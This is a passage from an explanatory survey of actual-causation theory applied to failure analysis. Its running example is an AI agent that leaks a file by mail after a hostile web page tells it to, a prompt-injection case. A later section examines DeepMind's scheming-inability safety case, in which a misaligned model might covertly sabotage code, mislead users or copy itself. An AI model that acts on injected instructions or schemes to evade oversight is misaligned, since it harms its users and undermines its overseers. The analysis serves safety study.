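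Beckers prefers the counterfactual NESS definition to the 2015 version because of how they treat a variant of the prisoner example, in which the third guard shoots only if the second does not. The first guard's loading of the gun still seems irrelevant, since nobody fired it, but the 2015 version makes it part of a cause. If the first guard had not loaded the gun and the second had pulled the trigger, the third would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived, while neither change alone would have saved him. Under the counterfactual NESS definition, the loading is not a cause, because the only sufficient set that needs it also includes the second guard's shot, which never happened.

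### Switches

Some factors change how a failure comes about but not whether it does. Suppose the agent has both a mail tool and an upload tool, and a routing setting R decides which one it uses. Let P mean that it mails the file out and Q that it uploads it:

P = R

Q = not R

F = P or Q

In the incident, R is 1 and the agent uses mail. If R had been 0, the agent would have leaked the file by uploading it instead. Most people would say that the setting did not cause the leak, just as a railway switch does not cause a train to arrive when both tracks lead to the same station.

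Under the 2015 version, R is a cause. If we hold Q at its actual value of 0 and change R to 0, then P is also 0 and the file goes nowhere. R is also a cause under the counterfactual NESS definition, because R = 1 acts through P, while R = 0 would act through Q, which is not on the same path.

A 2018 definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoids this by counting a factor as a cause only if some alternative value would not have NESS-caused the outcome along any path. R = 0 would have NESS-caused the outcome through Q, so R is not a cause. Unfortunately, the same rule implies that the hostile web page is not a cause in the preempted leak, because a harmless page would have NESS-caused the leak through L.

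Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to get both cases right. They start from a distinction between dependence, where the outcome would change if the cause did, and production, where influence passes from the cause to the outcome through intermediate steps. Their definition has three conditions for a single factor X with an alternative value:

- C1, dependence: changing X would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other variables set to chosen values. The analyst may only set variables that changing X would leave as they were, and the combination must have no member to spare.
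- C2, production: a path leads from X to the outcome, and every intermediate variable on it changes in this test and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- C3, asymmetry: if X had taken its alternative value, that value would not have met C1 and C2.

The restriction in C1 rules out the routing setting, R, as a cause of the leak. Changing R changes both P and Q, so the analyst may not hold either fixed. Changing R alone does not stop the leak, so R fails C1.

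In the preempted leak, changing W does not change A, so the analyst may set A to 0. Removing the page then prevents the leak, and both changes are needed. The path runs through E, which changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause. A harmless page would fail C1, because making it hostile again would guarantee the leak unless the analyst also removed M, and removing M alone prevents the leak. W is therefore a cause. The instruction fails C2, because its only path to the leak runs through L, which was 0 in the incident and stays 0 when the analyst removes the instruction.

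The definitions give these answers for the leak:

| Factor | But-for | 2005 version | 2015 version | Beckers–Vennekens | Counterfactual NESS | Productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, overdetermined leak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A or W, overdetermined leak | No | Yes | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W, preempted leak | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A, preempted leak | No | No | No | No | No | No |
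| R, routing setting | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Lee and Bareinboim claim that no earlier definition within the standard structural framework handles both switches and preemption. The table supports this for the earlier definitions it includes, but their comparison leaves out the structural definitions of Christopher Hitchcock and Ned Hall, which Halpern compared with his own. They also set aside accounts that need information beyond the causal model, such as a ranking of events by how normal they are.

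Whether a switch counts as a cause also depends on the variables in the model, as Halpern showed with three models of a railway switch. With one variable for which track the train takes, the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival under any version of the definition. With variables for whether each track is blocked, it is a cause under the older versions but not the 2015 one. It is a cause under all three versions only when "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, like P and Q above.

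Productive causation depends on the model too. If an analyst leaves out E and L and treats the instruction as fixed, the preempted leak reduces to F = W or not W, and the page is no longer a cause. The same thing happens if a backup agent would have sent the file but checks the outbox and finds that the first agent has already sent it. The first agent's action then works like a switch that determines which agent sends the file, so by this definition it did not cause the leak. Lee and Bareinboim can restore the expected answer by changing the outcome from "the file leaked" to "the first agent leaked the file".

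How the outcome is described can change what counts as its cause. Suppose Alice writes to a file on a server, and then Bob writes to the same file. If the server keeps the first write, only Alice caused the file's final contents. If it keeps the last write, only Bob did, and if it merges the two, both did. But if the outcome is just that the file is not empty, both are causes under all three policies, because either write would have been enough.

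Working backwards from cause to cause can also lead to something that did not cause the failure. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. An investigator who keeps asking "and what caused that?" therefore has to test whether each candidate caused the failure itself.

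Checking a definition by computer can be slow because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Lee and Bareinboim tested their algorithm on random models with 20 variables, each depending directly on at most three others, and the median run took less than a second. Checks of the 2015 version and both Beckers definitions exceeded a ten-second limit at around 12 variables.

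Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation right, and thinks we can at most show that it is useful. For prevention, the disagreements matter less than they appear to in the table, because the fixes for the leak are the same whatever an analyst calls A and W.

### Degrees of responsibility

M, A and W are all called causes, despite an obvious difference between them. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring this difference by each factor's degree of responsibility. For a cause, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of zero.

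The leak depends on M as things stand, so k is 0 and M's degree is 1. It depends on A only after someone removes W, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. W's degree is also 1/2. For a monotone failure whose factors do not depend on one another, k + 1 is the size of the smallest necessary set that contains the factor. That set is {M} for M and {A, W} for both A and W.

These numbers add up to 2 here, so they are not shares of blame. Adding a second unapproved channel, the upload tool U, changes the necessary sets to {M, U} and {A, W}, and M's degree drops from 1 to 1/2 even though the mail tool did the same thing as before. In a 17–2 vote, eight of the winner's supporters would have had to switch sides to change the result, so each of the 17 has a degree of 1/8. A factor's degree may therefore be low only because many other factors would have had to change with it to change the outcome.

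Necessary sets alone can give the wrong degree when there is preemption. In the preempted leak, {A, W} is still a minimal group whose removal prevents the failure, so the instruction would get a degree of 1/2. Its degree should be zero, because the instruction is not an actual cause there.

Dividing costs between companies requires shares that add up to one. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 software engineering conference paper, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a way to divide liability for a failure among the suppliers of a system's components without using the degree of responsibility. Each component has a specification, and "fixing" a component means replacing it with one that meets its specification. They look for minimal groups of components that would have prevented the failure if fixed together, which are the same as necessary sets. They also measure how far the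 system is past the point of failure, for example how far the braking force exceeds a limit.

In one of their examples, a car's emergency braking system has four components and produces a force of 420 when the limit is 250. Components A and B (unrelated to the factors above) are each off by 10, C is off by 8, and D, which computes the force, adds 10 too much. Fixing any two of A, B and C brings the force below 250. Fixing D, alone or with another component, makes no difference to whether the system fails.

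A component's liability is based on how much of the failure remains when the rest of a minimal group containing it is fixed, averaged over all such groups. A belongs to {A, B} and {A, C}. Fixing only B leaves the force at 380, which is 130 over the limit, and fixing only C leaves it 170 over, so A gets the average, 150. B also gets 150, and C gets 130, because fixing either A or B alone leaves the force 130 over. Dividing each figure by their total, 430, gives A and B about 35% each, C about 30%, and D nothing. The degree of responsibility would be 1/2 for each of A, B and C, because it doesn't depend on the size of an error.

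Aryan and colleagues compared their shares with Shapley values, a standard method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They generated 1,000 random linear systems for each size from 5 to 14 components. With groups limited to three components, the total difference between the two sets of shares exceeded 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 2, in at most 7.3% of the systems of each size. This is good agreement, but the systems were artificial. The method also needs an exact specification for every component and a numerical measure of how severe the failure is. Both are available for a braking system, but it is harder to specify what a language model should have done with an ambiguous instruction, or to measure how severe a failure a leaked file is.

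### Too many causes

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, object that the usual definitions admit far too many causes when an environment contains many objects. In their example, a robot moves along a line and pushes a block from position 50 to position 52, while an obstacle sits behind the robot at position 20. The block would not have moved if the obstacle had been right in front of it. Under these definitions, the obstacle's position is therefore a cause of the successful push, and it would still be one if the obstacle were three million metres away. In a room full of objects, every one of them would be a cause. Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle, in which the Queen of England's failure to water some flowers counts as a cause of their withering because she could have watered them.

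The 2015 version excludes some of the excess causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and nobody has poisoned it. Under the 2005 version, the antidote caused the person's survival, because the analyst may imagine that there was poison. The 2015 version does not allow this, although the antidote and the absence of poison together still count as a cause. No version excludes the obstacle, because the 2015 restriction applies only to the variables that the analyst holds fixed. The candidate cause can still take any alternative value, including "right in front of the block", so the obstacle passes even the plain but-for test. The list of factors for the leaked file avoids the problem only because the analyst chose a few factors and gave each one a definite alternative.

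Chuck and colleagues' reply is to look at how the outcome depends on the variables across many states. They divide the possible states into regions, and within each region the outcome depends on only some of the variables. With the obstacle near the block, the block's final position depends on both the robot and the obstacle. Everywhere else it depends on the robot alone. The actual push happened in the larger region, so the obstacle is not a functional actual cause. To keep the number of causes down, they choose the regions that minimise

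Σ (size of region × number of variables that matter in it)

The definition comes with an algorithm that learns the regions from recorded data. The definition matched accepted verdicts on a set of examples from the literature. The algorithm identified causes more accurately than rules based on closeness and similar cues in three simulated settings: random vectors, a small version of the game Breakout, and a robot pushing objects in two dimensions.

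This suits robots, since distant objects are mostly irrelevant to what they do. It may be less suitable for investigating rare failures, because the algorithm needs data from the part of the state space where the failure happened, and there may be little such data. The other common reply, covered in a later section, is to rank events by how normal they are and ignore far-fetched alternatives. Chuck and colleagues consider it impractical to write such a ranking by hand for a large environment.

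### When a caused outcome is a harm

An action can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone, as when a diner who leaves no tip in a country where nobody expects one causes the waiter to have less money. Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than a default level of wellbeing, and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The paper uses the 2015 definition of cause, so a preempting cause can do harm even if a backup would have done the same damage. In one example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, to avoid a stationary car that would have injured him more. Holding fixed that the two cars did not collide, steering into the fence caused an injury that Bob would otherwise have escaped, so it harmed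 him. But it did not "strictly" harm him, because he would have been worse off without the swerve. If the car could also have alerted Bob in time for him to avoid both the fence and the stationary car, steering into the fence did strictly harm him.

*Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, instead compares an action with a default action and measures harm as the expected wellbeing lost by not taking the default. Suppose half of patients die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but the first harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived untreated, 10% of all patients. Beckers and colleagues object that, on this account, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a disastrous allergic reaction, because the doctor took the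 default action. The basic measure also relies on the but-for test. If the default is a harmless page, the hostile page in the preempted leak counts as harmless, because the file would have gone out anyway. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a second version that follows an action's effect along chosen paths, but Beckers and colleagues argue that choosing the paths gives the analyst too much freedom to choose the answer. Beckers and colleagues' own account requires the analyst to choose a default level of wellbeing, which they admit reasonable people may dispute.

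## Assuming independent factors and a complete list

The analysis of the leaked file listed three factors: the mail tool M, the ambiguous instruction A and the hostile web page W. It assumed that an analyst could switch each factor on or off without changing the other two, and that the agent could send the file only by mail. If either assumption is wrong, the method can identify the wrong factor as necessary, and a fix based on it may fail.

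### Three meanings of independence

When people call factors independent, they may mean any of these:

- Separately changeable: someone could, at least in principle, set the factors to any combination of values.
- Distinct by definition: no factor's presence or absence follows from what another one means.
- Statistically unrelated: knowing whether one factor was present in a run gives no information about whether another was.

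The method requires investigators to test every combination of factors, so they must be able to change each factor separately. If they can't create one of the combinations, they can't tell whether it would produce the failure.

Factors that overlap in meaning always leave such a gap. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with a variable for each would have to include a case where she says "hello" loudly without saying "hello", which is impossible. The factors "the agent has a mail tool" and "the agent has at least one tool" overlap in the same way. Removing either stops the leak, so an analyst who listed both would report one root cause as two.

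The values of a single factor, on the other hand, should exclude one another. Suppose an analyst records the agent's channel as 1 for mail and 0 for upload. Neither value represents a run in which the agent uses no channel, so changing this variable cannot stop the leak. A factor may also need more than two values. Halpern and Hitchcock describe soldiers who obey a major over a sergeant when the two officers' orders conflict. A model in which each officer either orders a march or stays silent cannot represent this rule, because the orders never conflict. Similarly, if an explicit ban on sending files would make the agent ignore the web page, the analyst needs a third value for A besides "ambiguous" and "clear".

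The factors don't have to be statistically independent as long as the analyst intervenes. In the T-maze experiment, the floor at first always matched the pill's position, but the researchers could still set the two separately.

Statistical links between factors affect how much a fix will help, even though they don't change the sufficient sets. Suppose 10% of runs have an ambiguous instruction and 2% include a hostile page. If the two are unrelated, they occur together in 0.2% of runs. If hostile pages turn up only in runs that also have ambiguous instructions, they occur together in 2% of runs, and removing every hostile page would prevent no leaks.

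### An edit that changes two things

Even when two factors are separately changeable, a careless edit can change both. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, sets out three conditions that the philosopher James Woodward gave in 2003 for an ideal intervention on a factor:

1. It overrides whatever normally determines the factor.
2. It affects the outcome only through that factor.
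3. It is statistically independent of other causes of the outcome that act by other routes.

The third condition guards against the mix-up described earlier, where the customers who restrict the mail tool also write clearer instructions. An engineer can meet this condition by choosing at random which runs to change.

The second condition is easy to break when editing a prompt. Suppose the agent has both a mail tool and an upload tool, U, and neither needs approval. The mail tool's description in the prompt ends with a sentence, N, that encourages the agent to act on its own initiative without checking with the user. Without that sentence, the agent would always check first, and the user would stop it:

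F = (M or U) and N and (A or W)

An analyst who wants to test M deletes the mail tool's description, so that the agent no longer knows about the tool. The leak stops, and the analyst concludes that M was necessary. But the deletion also removed N. With U, A and W all present, the possible edits give these results:

| Edit to the prompt | M | N | Does the agent leak the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Yes |
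| Delete the whole description | 0 | 0 | No |
| Delete the tool but keep the sentence | 0 | 1 | Yes, by upload |
| Keep the tool but delete the sentence | 1 | 0 | No |

The sentence is necessary and the mail tool is not. The analyst saw only the first two rows, which cannot distinguish the two explanations. If the company removed the mail tool and someone later pasted the same sentence into the upload tool's description, the leak would return. (A later section covers real experiments in which one prompt edit changes several things.)

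If a supplier ships the tool and its description as a package that nobody can edit, the analyst should treat the package as one factor. The analyst can then conclude that removing the package prevents the leak, but not which part of it mattered.

Some factors are hard to change in isolation by any method. Dong discusses the distinction between treatments, such as a drug, and attributes, such as obesity, which nobody can change without changing other things about the person. A tool permission is like a treatment, while an agent's excessive eagerness to help is more like an attribute, because any retraining that reduced it would probably change much else. One influential view allows only treatments as causes. Dong is more permissive and argues that whether to count attributes as causes depends on the aim of the study and the effect of interest.

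### When one factor controls others

Separately changeable factors can still influence one another. Suppose a company-wide setting, S, lets every tool skip approval:

M = S

U = S

F = (M or U) and (A or W)

If the analyst lists all five factors and sets each by hand in every combination, the setting S appears in no sufficient set, because fixing M and U leaves it nothing to control. But switching S off in the original incident and letting the tools respond would have prevented the leak.

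Fixing M and U measures only the direct effect of S, the part that does not pass through other listed factors, and here that effect is zero. Letting M and U respond to S measures its total effect, which is what matters for prevention. The simplest remedy is to list either the setting or the tools it controls, but not both. With S, A and W on the list, the sufficient sets are {S, A} and {S, W}, and S is necessary.

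### Necessary relative to a list

Calling a factor necessary is a claim about every way the failure could have happened, so it holds only relative to a list of factors and routes to failure. When we added the upload tool to the list in an earlier section, the sets {U, A} and {U, W} joined {M, A} and {M, W}, and M was no longer necessary. If the agent had the upload tool all along but the analyst never listed it, the analyst would wrongly conclude that M was necessary.

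The written equation is still F = M and (A or W), so M still belongs to both sufficient sets. Running the incident again with M removed reveals that the equation is wrong, because the agent still uploads the file. Rechecking the reasoning would not reveal this, because the reasoning from the equation is valid.

Running every combination also gives a clue that the list is incomplete. Because the upload tool is available throughout, the agent leaks the file even when A or W is the only listed factor present. The analyst therefore finds {A} and {W} instead of the expected {M, A} and {M, W}. An ambiguous instruction cannot send a file by itself, so something missing from the list must have sent it. The run's log would show the call to the upload tool.

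Looking for other routes to the failure is more important than looking for further conditions on a known route. Suppose the mail tool needs a network connection, C, and the analyst leaves it out. The true equation is F = M and C and (A or W). M is still necessary, and the analyst has only missed another possible fix, cutting the connection. Leaving out the upload tool, which is another route to the failure, is worse because it makes M look necessary when it is not.

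Halpern and Hitchcock suggest something similar about causal models in general. Adding a small brush fire between a lightning strike and a forest fire leaves the structure essentially unchanged, but adding variables that create a new path to the outcome can change what counts as a cause. They propose checking whether the answer to "is this a cause?" stops changing as variables are added. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept the model, but if it keeps switching between yes and no, a lawyer could reasonably object to the use of any one of the models in court. They had no full mathematical account of when the answer will stay the same.

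An executed test also has limits. If an engineer rebuilds the incident on a machine that has no upload tool, removing M will stop the leak there but not in the real system. The agent may also use a backup route only occasionally. If it uploads the file in 5% of runs without mail, 20 runs have about a 36% chance of missing this, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. (Neural networks can have backup components too, as a later section explains.)

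The same caution applies to much larger failures. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that blocking an essential step in a route to catastrophe can reduce the risk from that route. A claim about overall risk also requires examining the alternative routes and any weaknesses they share.

### How broadly to describe a factor

The choice of variables can change which factors count as causes. Woodward accepts this in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015) but argues that some choices are better than others. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a traffic accident, which an engineer might reasonably blame on the road, an educator on poor driver training and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Choosing variables is partly subjective, but once the analyst has chosen them, the effects of changing their values are a matter of fact.

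This freedom makes it easy to produce a necessary factor. With both tools available, neither M nor U is necessary, but "the agent has some way to send files without approval" is. The same method works for any necessary set of a monotone failure, because joining its members with "or" gives a single necessary factor. For example, joining A and W gives "something prompts the agent to send the file".

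Taking this further leads to the factor "the agent could act", which is necessary for almost any failure an agent can cause, whether it leaks a file or buys the wrong plane ticket. It is equally necessary for everything useful the agent does, so it belongs to what Mackie called the causal field, and the only fix that follows from it is to switch the agent off. Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a general objection of this kind in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, arguing that Woodward's account of explanation puts too few limits on variables, and so either cannot favour high-level explanations or favours ones that are too abstract.

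One remedy is to define the outcome more carefully. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a man who dies shortly before his 80th birthday. His birth seems to pass the but-for test, since he could not have died without being born. But if the possible outcomes are that he died then or went on living, both require him to have been born, so his birth cannot be a cause in that model. Likewise, if the possible outcomes are "the agent finished the task and leaked the file" and "the agent finished the task without leaking it", both require that the agent could act.

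Another remedy is proportionality, which McDonald describes in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* as the requirement that changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect. "The agent could act" fails this requirement because it is true of both leaking and non-leaking runs. A description can also be too narrow. If W means that the page contains one exact sentence, a filter for that sentence would stop this attack but not a paraphrase of it. "The page tells the agent to send the file" is a better description if every wording has the same effect.

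In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward calls a broad factor a cause only if setting it to a given value has the same effect however that value comes about, with few or no exceptions. Temperature meets this condition for gas pressure because, once the temperature is fixed, the exact motions of the molecules make almost no further difference. Total cholesterol does not meet it for heart disease. Dong explains that the total combines a harmful type with a protective one, so two people with the same total can have very different risks.

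"Too much access", a common finding in incident reports, can fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent has mail, upload and web search, and an engineer leaves it with only one. If the ambiguous instruction is still in place, the leak stops when the remaining tool is search but continues when it is mail. "Some way to send files without approval" is a better finding, because any such channel would let the leak happen. It is also useful in practice if a single setting controls approval for every tool.

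### A safety argument built on necessary factors

Developers can use necessary factors to argue that a failure will not happen, as well as to explain one that did. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise the argument, which runs as follows:

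1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The argument is valid. If the harm requires both capabilities, lacking either one is enough to prevent it, so the conclusion holds even if the developer is wrong about one of the two absences. Test results support the second premise, that the model lacks both capabilities. The first premise, that both are necessary, depends on a complete list of routes to harm.

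The best reason to argue this way is that developers seem not to need a test for every way a misaligned model could cause harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who also worked at Google DeepMind, make this point in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A scheming model might sabotage code, mislead its users or copy itself elsewhere, but to do any of these it would have to understand its situation and avoid detection. A developer could then test for those two capabilities instead of hundreds of attacks. Barrett and colleagues praise the DeepMind case for its clear structure, for avoiding the harder task of proving that the model is aligned, and for listing many of its own possible flaws.

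The claim is strongest when limited to scheming. Scheming is covert by definition, so a model that cannot hide anything could not succeed at it. But the definition does not specify how much stealth a model needs, and the reviewers challenge this point most strongly. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found no case studies or detailed threat modelling to support this premise.

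The reviewers also offered counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both incidents were accidents that involved no concealment, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, so a scheming model might need only enough stealth to make a harmful change look like an honest mistake.

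Another objection is that the model's surroundings may supply what the model lacks. A prompt or stored memory can contain information about where the model is running and what it can access. The software that lets it act in many steps can combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful one. The deployed system then has situational awareness if either the model or its surroundings provide it, just as the agent could send the file by either mail or upload. Tests showing that the model lacks awareness rule out only one of these two sources.

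The reviewers recommend that the developer show that both capabilities are absent, not just one. In the terms used here, this would replace two necessary factors with a necessary set of two. The developer would then only have to claim that harm requires at least one of the capabilities, rather than both. This weaker premise is easier to defend, but it requires stronger test results.

Even that premise fails for some of the routes the reviewers describe. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, the assistant changes a configuration file, a reviewer approves the change, and a cascade of failures takes down cloud services. Stealth and situational awareness might contribute to such a failure, but neither is necessary. DeepMind could fairly answer that this is not scheming, and the text of its paper repeatedly limits the argument to scheming. But the headline claim covers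 any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Supporting the broad claim requires a complete list of routes to severe harm, which the argument does not provide. Shah and colleagues say their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are not exhaustive.

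Barrett and colleagues argue only that the safety case had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model would have caused it. DeepMind limited the case to that model and its immediate successors within four months, so it does not cover current models. Shah and colleagues had already warned that arguments from inability might soon stop applying, because they expected models to pass general tests of stealth and awareness before tests for particular kinds of harm. Once models pass the general tests, a developer who still relies on inability has to examine each route to harm, and so needs the list of routes that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

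## Searching for necessary factors in a system that cannot be inspected

The leaked file example came with an equation, so an analyst could find out what would have happened without a factor just by changing a 1 to a 0. Nobody has such an equation for a neural network that steers a car or a language model that runs an agent. The analyst has to treat these systems as black boxes, removing some factors and running the system again to see whether it still fails.

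Each test then requires a full run, and there are 2^n ways to choose which of n factors to remove. At two seconds a run, testing every combination would take 24 days for 20 factors and 68 years for 30.

Some questions take far fewer runs. For a monotone failure with n factors, removing each factor on its own finds every necessary factor in n runs. Finding one necessary set takes about as many. The analyst removes all the factors, puts them back one at a time, and takes a factor out again if the failure returns. The factors still missing at the end form a necessary set. For the leaked file, the order A, W, M leaves out only M, while the order M, A, W leaves out A and W. The tasks that take many more runs are finding the smallest necessary set, finding every necessary set, and dealing with failures that are not monotone.

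### Delta debugging

Software testers have a similar problem, because a bug report may include hundreds of lines of input of which only one matters. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe delta debugging, a method that shrinks a crashing input automatically:

1. Split the input into two parts and test each part alone.
2. If a part still causes the crash, throw away the rest and start again with that part.
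3. If no part does, remove each part in turn and test what remains. If the remainder causes the crash, continue with the remainder.
4. If that fails too, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat. Stop when the parts are single elements and removing any one of them prevents the crash.

The result is called 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element stops the crash. Removing two at once might still leave a smaller input that crashes the program, unless the failure is monotone. In a monotone failure, once removing one element has stopped the crash, removing another cannot bring it back.

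Delta debugging needs at most n² + 3n tests for n elements, or 460 for 20 elements. If a single element causes the crash regardless of the others, it needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or fewer than nine for 20 elements. In Zeller and Hildebrandt's case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of code. Delta debugging reduced these to three actions and one line in 139 runs, which took 35 minutes.

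That line contained a tag for a selection menu. The page had several such tags, and delta debugging returned only one of them. Printing a page with one menu tag was enough to crash the browser, so the set it found was sufficient for the crash but not necessary, and deleting the reported line would probably not have prevented the original crash.

In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, Zeller also used the search to find a fix. A compiler crashed on a short program, but not when he switched on 31 optional settings together. He inverted the test to find the smallest group of settings that prevented the crash, and found a single one after seven runs. He removed that setting from the list, searched again and found another. The remaining 29 together did not prevent the crash. In the terms used here, the absence of each of the first two settings was a necessary factor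 in the crash.

Any such search also depends on recognising the right failure. For one program, Zeller found a crashing input of 2,121 characters, but it caused a different crash from the original one. When he required the program to crash at the same point in its code as before, the shortest input the search found had 6,749 characters.

### A car crash as a causal model

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of actual causation to software-controlled machines, such as cars and robots. The test case is a simulated car of the kind described earlier, whose neural network steers using laser scans of the track ahead.

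Their causal model has two layers. The first has a variable for each obstacle, set to 1 if the obstacle is in place and 0 if the analyst has removed it. The second has a single variable, O, which is 1 if the run ends the same way as the original crash. The analyst finds O by running the simulator instead of solving an equation. No obstacle depends on another, so the analyst can remove any combination of them.

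The model treats the shape of the track as fixed background, much like Mackie's causal field. Only obstacles that the car's sensors detected can be part of an explanation, since an obstacle far beyond the crash site cannot have affected the car. Such an obstacle can still affect the tests, because a car that gets past the original crash site may reach it.

Elimelech and colleagues classify crashes by which obstacle the car hits. In one scene, the car still crashed after they removed an obstacle, but in a different place. If every crash counted as the same failure, the remaining obstacles would seem to explain the original crash, even though they did not reproduce it.

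This work dealt only with sufficient sets. Yaacov and colleagues added necessary sets in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations*, using the same model. A set is sufficient if O equals 1 when the analyst places the set on an empty track, and necessary if O equals 0 when the analyst removes the set from the original scene. In the crash described earlier, {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are sufficient, and {1, 3} is necessary.

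Classifying crashes by obstacle means that O is also 0 if the car misses the original obstacle but hits another one, so removing a necessary set prevents this particular crash but does not guarantee a safe run. Similarly, if an analyst counted a leak by mail and a leak by upload as different failures, removing the mail tool would appear to work even if the agent then uploaded the file. Narrow categories are useful for reproducing a failure, but for prevention it is safer to count every outcome that does the same harm as the same failure.

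### Guiding the search by responsibility

Yaacov and colleagues' algorithm finds a necessary set without trying every combination. It uses each obstacle's degree of responsibility to decide which removals to try first. Calculating the exact degrees would be as hard as the original problem, so the algorithm estimates them from a random sample:

1. Run the original scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that someone could move.
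2. Remove a random group of these obstacles, run the simulation, and repeat for a fixed number of runs.
3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any group that contains a smaller one on the list.
4. Give each obstacle a score of one divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it, or zero if there is none.
5. Rank the obstacles by score. Remove the top one from the original scene, then the top two, and so on until the outcome changes.
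6. Search within that group for a smaller one that still changes the outcome, and return a minimal group.

Suppose that, in the example above, the only random removals that avoid the crash are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. Neither contains the other, so obstacles 1, 2, 3 and 4 all score 1/3. The true degree for 1 and 3 is 1/2, because {1, 3} is a necessary set. If the algorithm breaks the tie in numerical order, it removes 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, when the car avoids the crash. Step 6 then drops obstacle 2 and returns {1, 3}, which is correct even though the scores were wrong.

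The algorithm always returns a valid necessary set if one exists, however poor the estimates are. In the worst case, step 5 removes every obstacle on the list. Yaacov and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a necessary set exists, because a car on an empty track has nothing to hit and would crash only if the track itself caused it.

In their experiments, however, they did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle that the car hit. The track was therefore never empty. The guarantee then requires that the car would not hit that obstacle if it were the only one on the track. This is likely for a well-trained car, but it is a stronger assumption than the one they state. (For the leaked file, the equivalent would be to rule out the answer "the agent should not have sent the file" and ask what led it to do so.)

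An algorithm guaranteed to return one necessary set may still miss a factor that is necessary on its own. For the leaked file, it could validly return {A, W}, even though removing M alone would also prevent the leak. A good ranking makes this less likely by putting M first, but removing each factor individually would show whether any is necessary on its own.

### How much the guidance saves

Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with a separate neural network driving the car in each. They generated 100 crashes on each of 12 LiteRacer tracks and three MetaDrive tracks. Each scene had between 15 and 19 obstacles, with the scenes split evenly among the five counts. The car had observed every obstacle in every scene, so all of them were possible causes.

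With 50 sampled removals, the guided search needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. The exhaustive search tries single obstacles, then pairs, then groups of three, and stops when the outcome changes. The savings ranged from 22% to 78% in LiteRacer and from 5% to 28% in MetaDrive, which is closer to real driving. On a long, wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the guided search needed 76 runs and the exhaustive search 301. On a curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, they needed 324 and 340.

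Even the exhaustive search needed far fewer than 2^n runs, because small necessary sets are common. With 18 removable obstacles, there are only 987 groups of one, two or three. The hardest case was a short, narrow LiteRacer track, where the exhaustive search needed 3,169 runs and the guided search 2,305. Some of those crashes must have required removing at least four obstacles.

The comparison did not include delta debugging. With Zeller's inverted test, delta debugging would need at most 378 runs for 18 obstacles, far fewer than 2,305, although its answer would only be 1-minimal. Many engineers would accept a 1-minimal answer to save that many runs, so it is unclear how much the responsibility ranking adds to older methods.

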